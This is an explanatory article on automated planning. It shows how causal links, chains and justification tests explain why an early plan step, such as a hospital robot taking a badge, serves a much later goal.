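# Explaining why an early step in a plan is needed for a much later goal

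## Plans, causal links and the question of why a step is there

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, works out a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Researchers have applied it to house building, turbine overhauls, underwater inspection and the running of electricity networks. A plan can be correct and still puzzle the people who have to follow or approve it. Often they are puzzled by an early step that is unrelated to the steps around it but makes a much later step possible. Plan explanation is the part of the field that tries to answer people who ask what such a step is for.

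### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, the simplest form of the subject, describes the world as a set of facts, such as "the robot is in the office". The facts that hold at a given moment make up the state. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023), in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, give the standard formal version. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Then a can take place in a state s if

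pre(a) ⊆ s,

and the state that follows is

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

To find the state after an action, a planner removes the facts that the action makes false, then adds those it makes true. All other facts stay the same. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, call this last rule the STRIPS assumption, after a planner of the early 1970s.

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of goal facts and a set of available actions. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and all the goal facts hold at the end. A step is one occurrence of an action in the plan.

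This model does not record what an action is useful for. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, cite the planning researcher McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice". It should describe what can happen and leave the choice of what to do to the planner. This keeps models simple to write, but the description of an action does not give the reason for a step, so anyone who wants that reason has to look at how the steps affect one another.

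### A robot with two deliveries

A hospital robot starts in the office. It must deliver lunch and medicine to the ward. It can travel between any two of four places (office, kitchen, ward, pharmacy), and each move ends its presence at the old place. The pharmacy is locked, and the badge that opens it lies in the office. A planner returns these ten steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
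|---|---|---|---|
| 1 take badge | robot in office | robot has badge | – |
| 2 go to kitchen | robot in office | robot in kitchen | robot in office |
| 3 load lunch | robot in kitchen | robot has lunch | – |
| 4 go to ward | robot in kitchen | robot in ward | robot in kitchen |
| 5 deliver lunch | robot in ward, robot has lunch | lunch delivered | robot has lunch |
| 6 go to pharmacy | robot in ward | robot at pharmacy | robot in ward |
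| 7 unlock pharmacy | robot at pharmacy, robot has badge | pharmacy unlocked | – |
| 8 take medicine | robot at pharmacy, pharmacy unlocked | robot has medicine | – |
| 9 go to ward | robot at pharmacy | robot in ward | robot at pharmacy |
| 10 deliver medicine | robot in ward, robot has medicine | medicine delivered | robot has medicine |

Someone reading down the list sees the badge first, then the steps for fetching lunch, which the robot can do without a badge. By step 5, half the job is complete and the robot has not used the badge.

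### Causal links and chains

A causal link is a triple (producer, fact, consumer). The producer is a step that makes the fact true, the consumer is a later step that has the fact among its preconditions, and no step between them makes the fact false. The triple (1, robot has badge, 7) is a causal link because step 1 gives the robot the badge, step 7 requires it, and none of steps 2 to 6 takes it away. Under the STRIPS assumption, the robot keeps the badge through those five steps because none of them mentions it.

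The clause about intermediate steps rules out some links that would otherwise qualify. Step 4 brings the robot to the ward, and step 10 requires it to be there, but (4, robot in ward, 10) is not a causal link because step 6 takes the robot away again. The link that supports the delivery of the medicine is (9, robot in ward, 10). Step 4 supplies the same fact only to steps 5 and 6.

The start and the goal need a place in the scheme too. It is common to add two dummy steps for them, as Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) do in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*. One comes before all the other steps and has the initial facts as its effects. The other comes last and has the goal facts as its preconditions, so the goal can be the consumer of a link like any other step.

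A chain is a sequence of causal links that runs from a step to the goal, with the consumer of each link as the producer of the next. For the badge it reads:

- (1 take badge, robot has badge, 7 unlock pharmacy)
- (7 unlock pharmacy, pharmacy unlocked, 8 take medicine)
- (8 take medicine, robot has medicine, 10 deliver medicine)
- (10 deliver medicine, medicine delivered, goal)

The robot takes the badge so that it can unlock the pharmacy, so that it can take the medicine, so that it can deliver it. This chain skips six of the ten steps. It is the only chain that starts at step 1, which makes the badge an easy case. Several chains start at step 4, because the robot goes to the ward both to deliver lunch and to set out from there for the pharmacy.

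A program can read such links off a finished plan. A chain of them shows how a step contributes to the goal, but not that the plan would fail without that step. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that even a redundant step can be the producer of a causal link, for example when the fact it supplies was already true.

### Three questions in one "why"

A person who points at step 1 and asks "why?" may want to know why the step is in the plan, why it comes so early, or why the planner chose it over something else. A causal chain fully answers only the first of these questions.

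A chain of causal links suits the question of why a step is in the plan at all. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, lists "why is this action in this plan?" as a separate question and describes the chain of causal links to the goal as one of the best-known ways to answer it.

The badge chain implies only that step 1 must come before step 7, so the robot could take the badge at any point during the lunch round. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) gives two grounds on which Tate's planner would put one action before another. Either the earlier action achieves a condition for the later one, or one action would undo an effect that some other action still depends on, and so has to fall outside the part of the plan where that effect must last. The badge comes before the lock on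 the first ground. It comes before everything else on the second, because the robot must be in the office to take the badge and it leaves the office in step 2. The reason for taking the badge so early is therefore step 2, which is not in the badge chain. The robot could instead deliver lunch, drive back to the office for the badge and carry on from there, but this would add an eleventh step.

The last kind of "why" is a contrastive question, one of the form "why this rather than that?" Chakraborti and colleagues treat it separately, as "why not this other plan?", and call the rival plan the foil. A good foil for the robot's plan is to collect both items and visit the ward once. The robot would take the badge, load lunch, go straight to the pharmacy, unlock it, take the medicine and then make both deliveries, in nine steps instead of ten. Every causal link in the ten-step plan is sound, and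 tracing those links would not reveal the shorter plan. Defending the longer plan requires a measure on which it does better, such as how early lunch reaches the ward (step 5 instead of step 8). The badge comes first in both plans, so explaining the choice of route does not explain why the robot takes the badge.

### The problem as Fox, Long and Magazzeni put it

In their 2017 paper, Fox and colleagues set out a programme for making planners explainable. They described a request for an explanation as an attempt to obtain knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. By that standard, "because it got me closer to the goal" is not an answer, since the questioner already knew that.

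The first difficulty they raised is that explaining a chosen action requires showing causality among actions. This is often obvious, as when one gets a key in order to open a door later. But an action early in a plan may support another much later, and then the connection may not be evident. In their practical example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer in the early afternoon to prepare for the evening peak.

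They also argued that whether people are asking for this depends on the plan. In a long and complex plan, the questioner may be unable to see which later action the puzzling one supports, and it can be enough to say that action A is there to allow action B. In a short plan, the same question more likely implies that the questioner would have done something else. This is plausible, but it is their own judgement, and they did not test it with users. The hospital plan also suggests that overall length may be the wrong thing to look at, since it has only ten steps and the badge is still five unrelated steps away from the lock.

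Fox and colleagues give an example of a short plan where a correct causal answer doesn't help the user. Two planetary rovers must collect rock and soil data, take a picture and transmit the results. The planner's solution has twelve steps and lasts about 53 time units. A user asks why Rover0 takes the rock sample at a certain waypoint. "So that Rover0 can transmit the rock data later" is true, but Fox and colleagues call it naive because the plan is short enough for anyone to see that. They therefore removed Rover0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. In the new plan Rover1 did all the work and the plan took about 63 time units, so Rover0 takes the sample because the plan would otherwise be longer.

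That still leaves the user wondering why Rover1 has to do everything else. Requiring the new plan to include Rover0 somewhere only made the planner add a single pointless drive. The eventual explanation was that Rover0 cannot get to the waypoint with the soil, and that only Rover1 carries the camera needed for the picture. The rock sample is the one task Rover0 can perform. No causal link in the original plan contains that reason, because causal links connect only the plan's steps and don't record what the rovers are unable to do.

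### From goal structure to causal links

Planning researchers recorded links between steps decades before anyone proposed showing them to users. They wanted planners that searched better and plans that could recover when something went wrong. STRIPS, which planned for a robot called Shakey, already kept tables of how the operators in a plan depended on the state of the world. Kambhampati and Hendler recall a film in which the head of the laboratory moves Shakey's boxes in the middle of a plan, and the program monitoring the plan uses this stored information to recover.

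Tate's planner Nonlin, built to produce project networks for tasks such as house building, kept this record explicitly in a table that he called the goal structure. One entry records that "scaffolding erected" has to be true at node 6 of the plan and that node 4 made it true. Tate called node 4 a contributor and the stretch between the two nodes a range. An entry for the robot would record that "robot has badge" must be true at step 7 and comes from step 1. Nonlin used the table to distinguish effects that a later step relied on from side effects that another step could safely undo. Tate remarked that the goal structure held information "difficult to extract from the detail of the plan itself". A person who can't see why the robot needs the badge has much the same difficulty.

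In *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (1983), he counted the goal structure among the planner's most important contributions. He added that the STRIPS tables of 1972 had held most of the same information, though he believed nobody had used them this way. A causal link names exactly one producer, whereas an entry in Nonlin's table could list several possible contributors, and the planner chose among them only when a conflict forced it to.

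Kambhampati used the record to define what makes a plan correct. In *A Theory of Plan Modification* (1990), he described a plan's "validation structure" as an explanation of why the plan is correct, given the planner's knowledge of the domain. The longer account by Kambhampati and Hendler defines a validation as four items: an effect, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies and the step that requires that condition. The structure is consistent if every condition and goal has a validation, no step in between breaks a validation, and a chain of further validations connects each one to a goal.

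For an early step, the relevant requirement is that a chain of links leads from it to a goal. If the ward cancels the medicine, the link from the badge to the lock still satisfies the definition of a causal link, because step 1 still supplies what step 7 requires. But the link no longer leads to a goal, so Kambhampati and Hendler would class it as unnecessary. A single link shows that one step serves another, but one has to follow the chain to its end to find a reason to carry out either step. Kambhampati and Hendler used this analysis to repair plans. When a problem changed, their system PRIAR removed the parts of the old plan that had lost their purpose and planned only for what was missing. In their tests, this reduced the computation needed for planning by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

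*Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblitt, 1991) introduced the triple in its present form and presented its procedure as a version of Tate's Nonlin without variables. Polyak and Tate find causal links similar to entries in the goal structure. Both mark an interval over which a fact must stay true, and the planner checks for steps that would undo that fact during the interval. Sreedharan and colleagues trace the use of whole chains of causal links as explanations for people to a 2012 work by Bastian Seegebarth and colleagues, more than twenty years after the triple and thirty-five after Tate's table.

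## Extracting causal links from a finished plan

Planners that build on McAllester and Rosenblitt's triple store the causal links in the plan itself. In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe one such planner, PANDA, which works out how to wire up a home theatre and then guides a person through the job. A PANDA plan consists of steps, constraints on their variables, a partial order and a set of causal links. PANDA accepts a plan as a solution only if every precondition has a link that no other step could break. To explain a step, a program can look up the links that start at that step.

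A forward-search planner leaves no such record. It starts from the initial state, applies actions until it reaches a state in which the goal holds, and returns only the sequence of steps. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz used one such planner, Fast Downward, for a robot that explains its steps aloud, so they had to work out the connections between steps afterwards.

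### Two ways to find the links

The procedure that Lindner and Olz give runs backwards through the plan:

1. Add the dummy steps for the initial state and the goal.
2. Take a consumer and one fact that it needs.
3. Go back from the consumer, one step at a time, to the first step that makes the fact true. If there is none, the producer is the initial state.
4. Record the triple (producer, fact, consumer), and repeat for every other precondition and goal fact.

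The procedure never checks whether a step in between undoes the fact, because the check is unnecessary in a valid plan. If a step undid the fact after the nearest producer, the fact would be false when the consumer needed it, and the plan would fail.

A single forward pass finds the same links. It keeps a table, here called `latest`, that holds the most recent producer of every fact that is currently true:

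```
latest[f] = initial state, for every initial fact f
for each step i, in order:
    for each precondition f of i:         record (latest[f], f, i)
    for each fact f that i makes false:   clear latest[f]
    for each fact f that i makes true:    latest[f] = i
for each goal fact f:                     record (latest[f], f, goal)
```

Both methods produce one link for each precondition and each goal fact, but the backward scan can take much more work on long plans. With n steps and at most p preconditions per step, it looks at up to pn(n+1)/2 positions, plus up to n+1 for each goal fact. The forward pass makes one look-up per precondition or goal fact and one change to the table per effect. For a thousand steps with two preconditions each, the scan looks at about a million positions in the worst case, while the forward pass takes a few thousand operations. The difference doesn't matter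 for the robot's ten steps, where the scan looks at 34 positions and the forward pass makes 16 look-ups and 16 changes.

The forward pass also exposes a broken plan, because it finds an empty entry where a precondition doesn't hold. The backward scan would record a link from an earlier producer of the fact, even though a step in between had undone it. Both methods assume a single sequence of steps, which a policy does not provide.

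### The sixteen links of the robot's plan

For the hospital robot, either method gives this result:

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| initial state | robot in office | 1 take badge |
| initial state | robot in office | 2 go to kitchen |
| 2 go to kitchen | robot in kitchen | 3 load lunch |
| 2 go to kitchen | robot in kitchen | 4 go to ward |
| 4 go to ward | robot in ward | 5 deliver lunch |
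| 3 load lunch | robot has lunch | 5 deliver lunch |
| 4 go to ward | robot in ward | 6 go to pharmacy |
| 6 go to pharmacy | robot at pharmacy | 7 unlock pharmacy |
| **1 take badge** | **robot has badge** | **7 unlock pharmacy** |
| 6 go to pharmacy | robot at pharmacy | 8 take medicine |
| 7 unlock pharmacy | pharmacy unlocked | 8 take medicine |
| 6 go to pharmacy | robot at pharmacy | 9 go to ward |
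| 9 go to ward | robot in ward | 10 deliver medicine |
| 8 take medicine | robot has medicine | 10 deliver medicine |
| 5 deliver lunch | lunch delivered | goal |
| 10 deliver medicine | medicine delivered | goal |

Step 1 is the producer in only one row, where step 7 is the consumer. Ten of the sixteen links record only that the robot was in the right place.

### When a fact has several producers

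A fact can have other candidate producers besides the nearest one. Lindner and Olz give the example of a robot that serves coffee and then water to someone whose order has three goal facts: a drink served, coffee served and water served. Both actions make "drink served" true, so either could be its producer.

In the forward pass, the rules differ in only one line. Overwriting the table entry gives the nearest producer, here the water. Writing to the entry only when it is empty gives the earliest producer since the fact last became true, here the coffee. Keeping a list of producers gives both. If the robot serves the water first, the first two rules swap results, even though the same drinks were ordered. Lindner and Olz conclude that no simple rule of this kind can identify which action the robot carried out in order to serve a drink. That requires knowledge about the world, such as that people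 have water on the side with their coffee. Keeping all the producers avoids choosing the wrong one, but it can give a long plan too many links to read easily.

In the hospital plan, the three rules agree because each fact has only one producer between when it becomes true and when a step needs it. If the robot also picked up a spare badge in the kitchen, the nearest-producer rule would leave step 1 without a link, which raises the separate question of whether the plan needs both badges.

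### Threats and the orderings that links require

In a valid sequence, every step that would undo the fact of a link already lies outside the stretch between producer and consumer. Such a step becomes a threat once somebody tries to move steps around. This happens in plan deordering, which removes orderings from a sequence for as long as the plan still works in every order that remains. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, compare methods for doing so. There are two ways to deal with a threat: place the threatening step before the producer (promotion) or after the consumer (demotion). Where Tate gave two grounds for putting one action before another, Islam and colleagues use three labels:

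- Producer–consumer: the earlier step supplies a fact that the later one needs.
- Consumer–threat: the earlier step needs a fact that the later one undoes.
- Threat–producer: the earlier step undoes a fact that the later one then supplies to some consumer.

In the robot's plan, steps 1 and 7 have a producer–consumer ordering, and steps 1 and 2 have a consumer–threat ordering. All nine pairs of neighbouring steps are ordered for one of these two reasons, five as producer–consumer and four as consumer–threat. Deordering therefore removes no ordering constraints between neighbouring steps, and the plan stays as it is.

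Now suppose that the badge is a digital code which the robot can download anywhere. Step 1 then has no location among its preconditions, and the robot can take the badge at any time before step 7. Islam and colleagues measure this kind of freedom with a score called flex,

flex = 1 − (number of ordered pairs) / (n(n−1)/2),

which is the share of all pairs of steps that may occur in either order. It is 0 for the original plan. With the digital badge it is 5/45, or about 0.11, because step 1 has no fixed order relative to steps 2 to 6.

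The fastest method in their comparison, explanation-based order generalization, first builds one causal link for every precondition, always from the earliest available producer. It then adds only the orderings that protect those links. Choosing an early producer helps because a step ordered after a late producer must also come after everything that has to precede that producer. *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution* (2024) claims only that this rule makes unnecessary orderings less likely.

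*Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) examines two published algorithms, one that links each needed fact to the latest step that produces it and one that links it to the earliest, and gives a small plan for each on which it keeps unnecessary orderings. The earliest-producer rule can do this when a step needs two facts, an early step supplies one of them, and a later step supplies both. The rule then ties the step to both suppliers, although the later one would be enough. The latest-producer rule can do this when a later step supplies a fact that an earlier step already provided, because the step that needs the fact then has to wait for a step it could do without.

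Bäckström also showed that finding the fewest orderings a plan can have is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The proof uses a plan whose last step needs many facts, while each earlier step supplies some of them. Minimizing the orderings then means choosing the fewest steps that together supply all the facts, a well-known hard problem. A program can instead test the orderings one at a time and drop each one the plan doesn't need, which takes polynomial time if checking a plan does. No ordering can then be removed, but a different choice of producers might have left fewer in total. So the links that a program extracts are one valid account of the plan among several, and may not be the sparsest.

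Some orderings reflect only the planner's choice. In Bäckström's example, a small factory assembles a toy car in nine actions that take 29 time units when run one after another. Removing orderings and running actions in parallel where possible cuts the time to 25 units, and reversing the order in which the factory mounts the wheels and the top cuts it to 16. The two mounting operations cannot overlap, so one has to come first, but neither supplies anything the other needs. If someone asks why the wheels come so early, the answer may be only that the planner chose that order.

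Even a producer–consumer ordering can be an accident of this sort. For example, a robot leaves the office to deliver post, comes back, leaves again to water the plants and comes back again. Its second departure requires it to be in the office, and its first return puts it there, so a causal link connects the errands and the post appears to have to come first. Block deordering treats each errand as a unit that starts and ends in the office, so either can go first. On 3,345 plans from 46 benchmark domains, Islam and colleagues found a mean flex of 0.247 with order generalization and 0.339 with block deordering. A method that searches for the smallest possible set of orderings without forming blocks also averaged 0.247, but it solved only 81.4 per cent of the plans, and Islam and colleagues used the order-generalization score for the rest.

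### Effects that occur only under a condition

So far, every action has had the same effects each time, but a conditional effect occurs only if some further fact holds when the action happens. To extract links from a plan with conditional effects, a program first has to simulate the plan to see which of them occur. If a consumer relies on one, the producer also needs its condition to hold, so the condition requires its own link. A condition needs a link only if some later step or goal relies on the effect, so the program has to work back from the goal as well as forward from the start.

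A harder case is a step that prevents an effect. Suppose the robot carries the badge in a pouch and loses the badge on the drive to the ward if the pouch is open. An early step closes the pouch. No later step has "pouch closed" as a precondition, so the ordinary extraction finds no link from this step, but without it the robot would reach the pharmacy with no badge. Islam and colleagues describe an algorithm, DConE, that adds a fourth label, obstructor–consumer, for an earlier step that prevents a later step's conditional effect. In this example, the label links closing the pouch to the drive to the ward.

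### What the action model leaves out

Each link depends on a precondition that somebody wrote into the model. Suppose the modeller forgets that unlocking the pharmacy requires the badge and leaves "robot has badge" out of the preconditions of step 7. The extraction then gives fifteen links, none with step 1 as the producer, so taking the badge appears unnecessary. Neither method reports an error, because the ten-step plan is still valid under the faulty model. A planner that used this model to find the shortest plan would omit step 1, and the robot would be unable to unlock the pharmacy.

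A superfluous precondition, by contrast, adds misleading links. If the modeller requires the badge for every move, four new links appear, from step 1 to steps 2, 4, 6 and 9. The first of these makes it seem that the robot takes the badge so that it can go to the kitchen.

Lindner and Olz's demonstration contains a slip of the first kind. Their robot asks someone to open the laboratory door, drives in from the office and asks someone to close the door again. In the model as printed, driving into the laboratory requires only that the robot is in the office, so no causal link runs from opening the door to driving through it. Driving alone would achieve the goal, which is to be in the laboratory with the office protected from noise. The robot presumably ran on a fuller model, because the planner returned all three steps. A program that extracts links can't fill in the missing requirement, although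 a reader who knows about doors does so without noticing.

### Records that a planner keeps as it works

Causal links also stop at the initial state. The table traces step 1 back to the fact that the robot is in the office, but doesn't record where the planner got that fact. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, extended the planner SHOP3 to keep this information. SHOP3 is a hierarchical planner, which means it starts from a task, such as a delivery, and breaks it into smaller tasks until it reaches actions that someone can carry out. As it plans, the extended version records which steps establish the preconditions of others, which parts of the domain model each decision comes from, and which sources supplied the information. SHOP3 already recorded the links between steps, because the developers had added that feature to help it repair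 broken plans.

Recording during planning also helps with preconditions that no action directly makes true. SHOP3 can derive such facts with logical rules. For example, a hospital model might contain a rule that the pharmacy is accessible if it is unlocked or if a pharmacist is present. No step would have "pharmacy accessible" among its effects, so a backward scan for that fact would find nothing. SHOP3's theorem prover records which facts it used in a derivation, so a program can trace those facts to the steps that produced them. Friedman and colleagues did not yet record the rules themselves, though they considered this a trivial addition.

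Their system translates these records into PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where information comes from. Planned tasks become activities, the people or machines that perform them become agents, and beliefs and information sources become entities. For every node m of the resulting graph, it computes a collection E(m) of sets of starting assumptions, each of which is enough to support m. To test whether m depends on some group of elements N, it discards every set that contains a member of N:

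E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}.

If nothing is left, m needs at least one element of N. In Friedman and colleagues' example, either an aircraft or a ground rover can obtain and transmit an image. The rover's route relies on a low-reliability terrain map. If a user withdraws that map, the rover's route is lost but the aircraft's remains, so the goal doesn't depend on the map. They also claim that the recording does not make the planner less efficient, and offer a demonstration in a visualization tool as support.

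### Links and chains in temporal logic

A planner can also require causal links while it builds a plan. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this to generate scenarios for organizations that prepare for several possible futures, such as a war or a blocked shipping route. A scenario is a sequence of events within a fixed budget, with no goal state to reach. To rule out sequences in which events happen for no reason, Polyscene requires most actions to lead to later events through causal links. During the search, its solver rejects sequences that break this rule.

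It states the rule in linear temporal logic over finite sequences, whose formulas describe what holds at the next position or until some later one. Write Chg_v for "this action changes the variable v" and Reads_v for "v occurs in this action's precondition". An action has a link to a later action with the property θ if

LinksTo(θ) = ⋁_v ( Chg_v ∧ ○(¬Chg_v U (Reads_v ∧ θ)) ).

The circle means "at the next position", U means "until", and the large ⋁ means "for at least one variable v". For the badge, the formula holds at step 1 because that step changes "robot has badge" and no other step changes it before step 7 reads it.

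Chains are built up from this formula. For an actor g, a chain of length zero is an action that serves g's objectives, or a reply by g to an earlier action aimed at g. Longer chains follow by repetition:

Chain_g^(k+1) = Chain_g^1 ∨ LinksTo(ActorActs ∧ Chain_g^k),

where Chain_g^1 is the chain of length zero and ActorActs means that some actor, as opposed to chance, performs the action. In an example based on the oil crisis of 1973, war breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, and a cartel responds with an embargo. A link runs from the war to the resupply and another from the resupply to the embargo. The embargo passes the test only because the model gives the cartel a wish for it. Without that wish it would start no chain, and Polyscene would reject the whole story.

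Polyscene's link differs slightly from the standard causal link because its producer is the last action that changed the variable. An action that sets a fact to true when it is already true doesn't count. For true-or-false facts, this is the earliest-producer rule without the links from the initial state. For numbers, it can produce misleading links, because the formula checks only that the later action reads the variable, not that the change helped. If a robot's first drive lowers its battery from 90 to 80 per cent and its second drive requires at least 20, the formula links the first drive to the second, even though the first only used up charge.

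## Testing whether the early step is needed

A step can be connected to the goal by a chain of causal links without being needed. For example, a door is closed at the start and must be closed at the end, and the plan is to open it and then close it.

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 open door | door closed | door open | door closed |
| 2 close door | door open | door closed | door open |

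Step 1 opens the door, which step 2 requires, and step 2 closes it, which the goal requires, so a complete chain runs from step 1 to the goal. Removing either step alone breaks the plan. Without step 1, the robot can't close the door because it isn't open, and without step 2, the door stays open. But the robot can skip both steps and still meet the goal, because the door was closed from the start. "The robot opens the door so that it can close it" correctly describes the link between the steps, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to do either.

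### Four notions of justification

*A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) defines several increasingly strict meanings of "this plan has no useless steps", four of which are relevant here.

Backward justification is the weakest test. A step is backward justified if it supplies a fact to the goal or to another backward-justified step, and no step in between makes that fact false or makes it true again. The test works backward through the plan and deletes each step that supplies nothing to the goal or to a step already kept. Both door steps pass this test, which is equivalent to requiring a chain under the nearest-producer rule.

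A step is well-justified if the plan fails without it. The test is to delete the step, simulate the rest of the plan and check whether every precondition and the goal still hold. Both door steps also pass this test. For actions without conditional effects, Sreedharan and colleagues note that a well-justified step must produce some causal link, so the plan can do without a step that produces none. This rule doesn't hold for actions with conditional effects. For example, closing the robot's pouch produces no ordinary causal link, but the plan fails when that step is removed.

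Greedy justification also takes account of what the deletion does to later steps. The test has three stages:

1. Delete the step.
2. Delete every step whose preconditions no longer hold, and repeat until the robot can carry out all the steps that remain.
3. Check the goal. If it still holds, the original step was not greedily justified.

If we delete "open door" (step 1), "close door" (step 2) becomes impossible, so we delete it too. The door is still closed at the end, so step 1 fails the test. If we delete only "close door", the door ends up open, so step 2 passes. We would therefore tell someone who asked that the robot needn't open the door but must close it, although the two steps are useless together. The second answer is right only if the robot opens the door.

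A plan as a whole is perfectly justified if removing one or more of its steps always makes it invalid. The door plan is not perfectly justified because it remains valid without the pair of steps.

| Notion | What has to hold | 1 open door | 2 close door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | a chain leads to the goal | passes | passes |
| Well | the plan fails without the step | passes | passes |
| Greedy | the plan fails without the step and the steps that become impossible | fails | passes |
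| Perfect | no group of steps can go | the plan fails | the plan fails |

The greedy test finds the useless pair here, but it can miss larger groups. Suppose two doors start closed and must be closed at the end. The robot opens door A, opens door B, and presses a button that closes both doors but works only when both are open. If we delete "open door A", the button no longer works, so the test deletes the button press too, but door B is still open and the goal fails. Deleting "open door B" fails in the same way, and deleting the button press leaves both doors open. Each step is therefore greedily justified, even though the robot could skip all three.

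These results depend on how the actions are defined. If "close door" did not require an open door, the robot could "close" a door that was already closed. Deleting step 1 alone would then leave a valid plan, so the plain removal test would be enough to show that step 1 is unnecessary.

### How hard the tests are

Testing one step of a totally ordered plan takes little computation. A program deletes the step and simulates the rest, so testing every step of a thousand-step plan takes a thousand simulations. The greedy test is also fast. Fink and Yang give a bound of O((P+E)·n²) for making a totally ordered plan greedily justified, where n is the number of steps, P the total number of preconditions and E the total number of effects.

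Testing every group of steps quickly becomes impractical, since ten steps form 1,023 groups and a hundred form about 10³⁰. Fink and Yang proved that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, even when the plan is a simple sequence. Olz and Bercher (2019) state the exact question behind this result in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, which is whether a plan contains a group of steps, not necessarily adjacent, that can be removed. This problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as the other problems in its class, but that a proposed answer is quick to check, in this case by deleting the group and running the simulation.

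In a partially ordered plan, even a single step can be hard to test, depending on which changes are allowed after it is deleted. If the remaining plan has to work unchanged, the check still takes polynomial time. Olz and Bercher argue that this check is too strict, because it often rejects deletions that would work after a little reordering. In their example, four steps each achieve one goal fact, and a fifth supplies two other facts that steps 3 and 4 need. Without the fifth step, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because step 2 undoes the fact that step 3 needs. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 works because step 4 supplies that fact again. The fifth step is therefore unnecessary only if the right orderings and links are added after it is deleted.

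Olz and Bercher proved that deciding whether such a repair exists is NP-complete, even for one given step. They first defined a problem about graphs in which arrows connect points and some of the points are grouped in pairs. The task is to decide whether deleting at most one point from each pair can remove all cycles. They showed that this problem is as hard as a standard problem in logic, and then that step removal is as hard as the graph problem. A quick answer that a partially ordered plan needs a step may therefore hold only if the rest of the plan is not rearranged.

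Olz and Bercher call an explanation that follows the chain from a redundant step to the goal "of doubtful use". They suggest deleting such steps first, so that nobody can ask about them. This is sensible while someone may still change the plan, but it doesn't help someone reviewing a plan that another team has already approved or that the robot has begun to carry out.

### How many steps are redundant in practice

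Planners that search for any valid plan rather than the best one often return plans with many redundant steps, as Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani note in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, counted the redundant steps in 700 plans from two international planning competitions, using the tracks in which the aim is to find a plan as fast as possible. On average, about 4 per cent of the steps were redundant in plans from the planners LAMA and BFWS, 12 per cent in plans from Madagascar and almost 23 per cent in plans from YAHSP3. Several domains had no redundant steps from any planner, but more than half of the steps in YAHSP3's five plans for a hiking domain were redundant.

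To find these steps, Salerno and colleagues turn the plan into a new planning problem. At each position in the original plan, the planner can either carry out the step or skip it at no cost. The preconditions and the goal stay the same, so an optimal solution is the lowest-cost valid selection of the original steps in their original order. An optimal planner could still keep unnecessary steps that cost nothing, because skipping them wouldn't lower the total. Salerno and colleagues therefore give each of these steps a cost of 1 and scale up all the other costs, so that removing one step that originally had a cost always saves more than removing every free one.

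With 30 minutes per plan, this method solved 688 of the 700 problems. The earlier method of Balyo and colleagues, which translates the question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, solved 687. The new method was faster on 608 plans and the older one on 77. The gap was larger when Salerno and colleagues added a fuel tank to one domain, so that every move used up the fuel and the robot had to refuel before the next. Each move then depends on a fact that many steps make true and many make false. The formula became so large that the older method ran out of memory on every plan, while the new one solved them all.

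A perfectly justified plan is not always the shortest plan that can be made from the original steps. Salerno and colleagues give a plan of five steps whose first two cancel out. Deleting those two leaves three steps, none of which is redundant. But the first and fourth steps alone also solve the problem. The first step is therefore absent from one perfectly justified version of the plan but necessary in another, so there is no single answer to whether the original plan needed it.

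Only 0.7 per cent of the steps in the 700 plans were redundant because they had no effect that could serve the goal even indirectly. The share of all redundant steps was far higher, so filtering out that 0.7 per cent would remove few of them. Most redundant steps therefore make something true that a later step or the goal requires, and a program that looks for a plausible use for them could find one.

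The obvious kind becomes common when goals are removed. When Salerno and colleagues kept only a quarter of each problem's goals, the share rose to 41 per cent. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya study a related case, in which the budget no longer covers the whole plan, and steps can be dropped but not added or reordered. They assign each goal a value and look for the most valuable valid selection of steps within the budget. If the hospital allows its robot only nine steps, the robot can no longer make both deliveries. If lunch is worth more, the robot skips the badge and everything that depends on it. If the medicine is worth more, the robot skips loading and delivering lunch but still drives through the kitchen and the ward, because the plan contains no other route to the pharmacy.

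### Proving need without trying every group

A program can often prove quickly that a plan needs a particular step. A plan action landmark is a step that belongs to every valid selection of a plan's steps. Recognizing all such landmarks is as intractable as testing for perfect justification, but Salerno and colleagues describe two kinds that are easy to find.

The simpler kind of proof works backwards from the goal. If only one step in the plan makes a goal fact true, and the fact did not hold at the start, every valid selection of steps includes that step. The same reasoning applies to that step's preconditions. In the hospital plan, only step 10 delivers the medicine, only step 8 supplies it, only step 7 unlocks the pharmacy and only step 1 provides a badge, so the plan needs step 1. This is stronger than following the causal chain, because at each stage the program checks that neither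 another earlier step nor the initial state could have supplied the fact. Such proofs can also serve as explanations.

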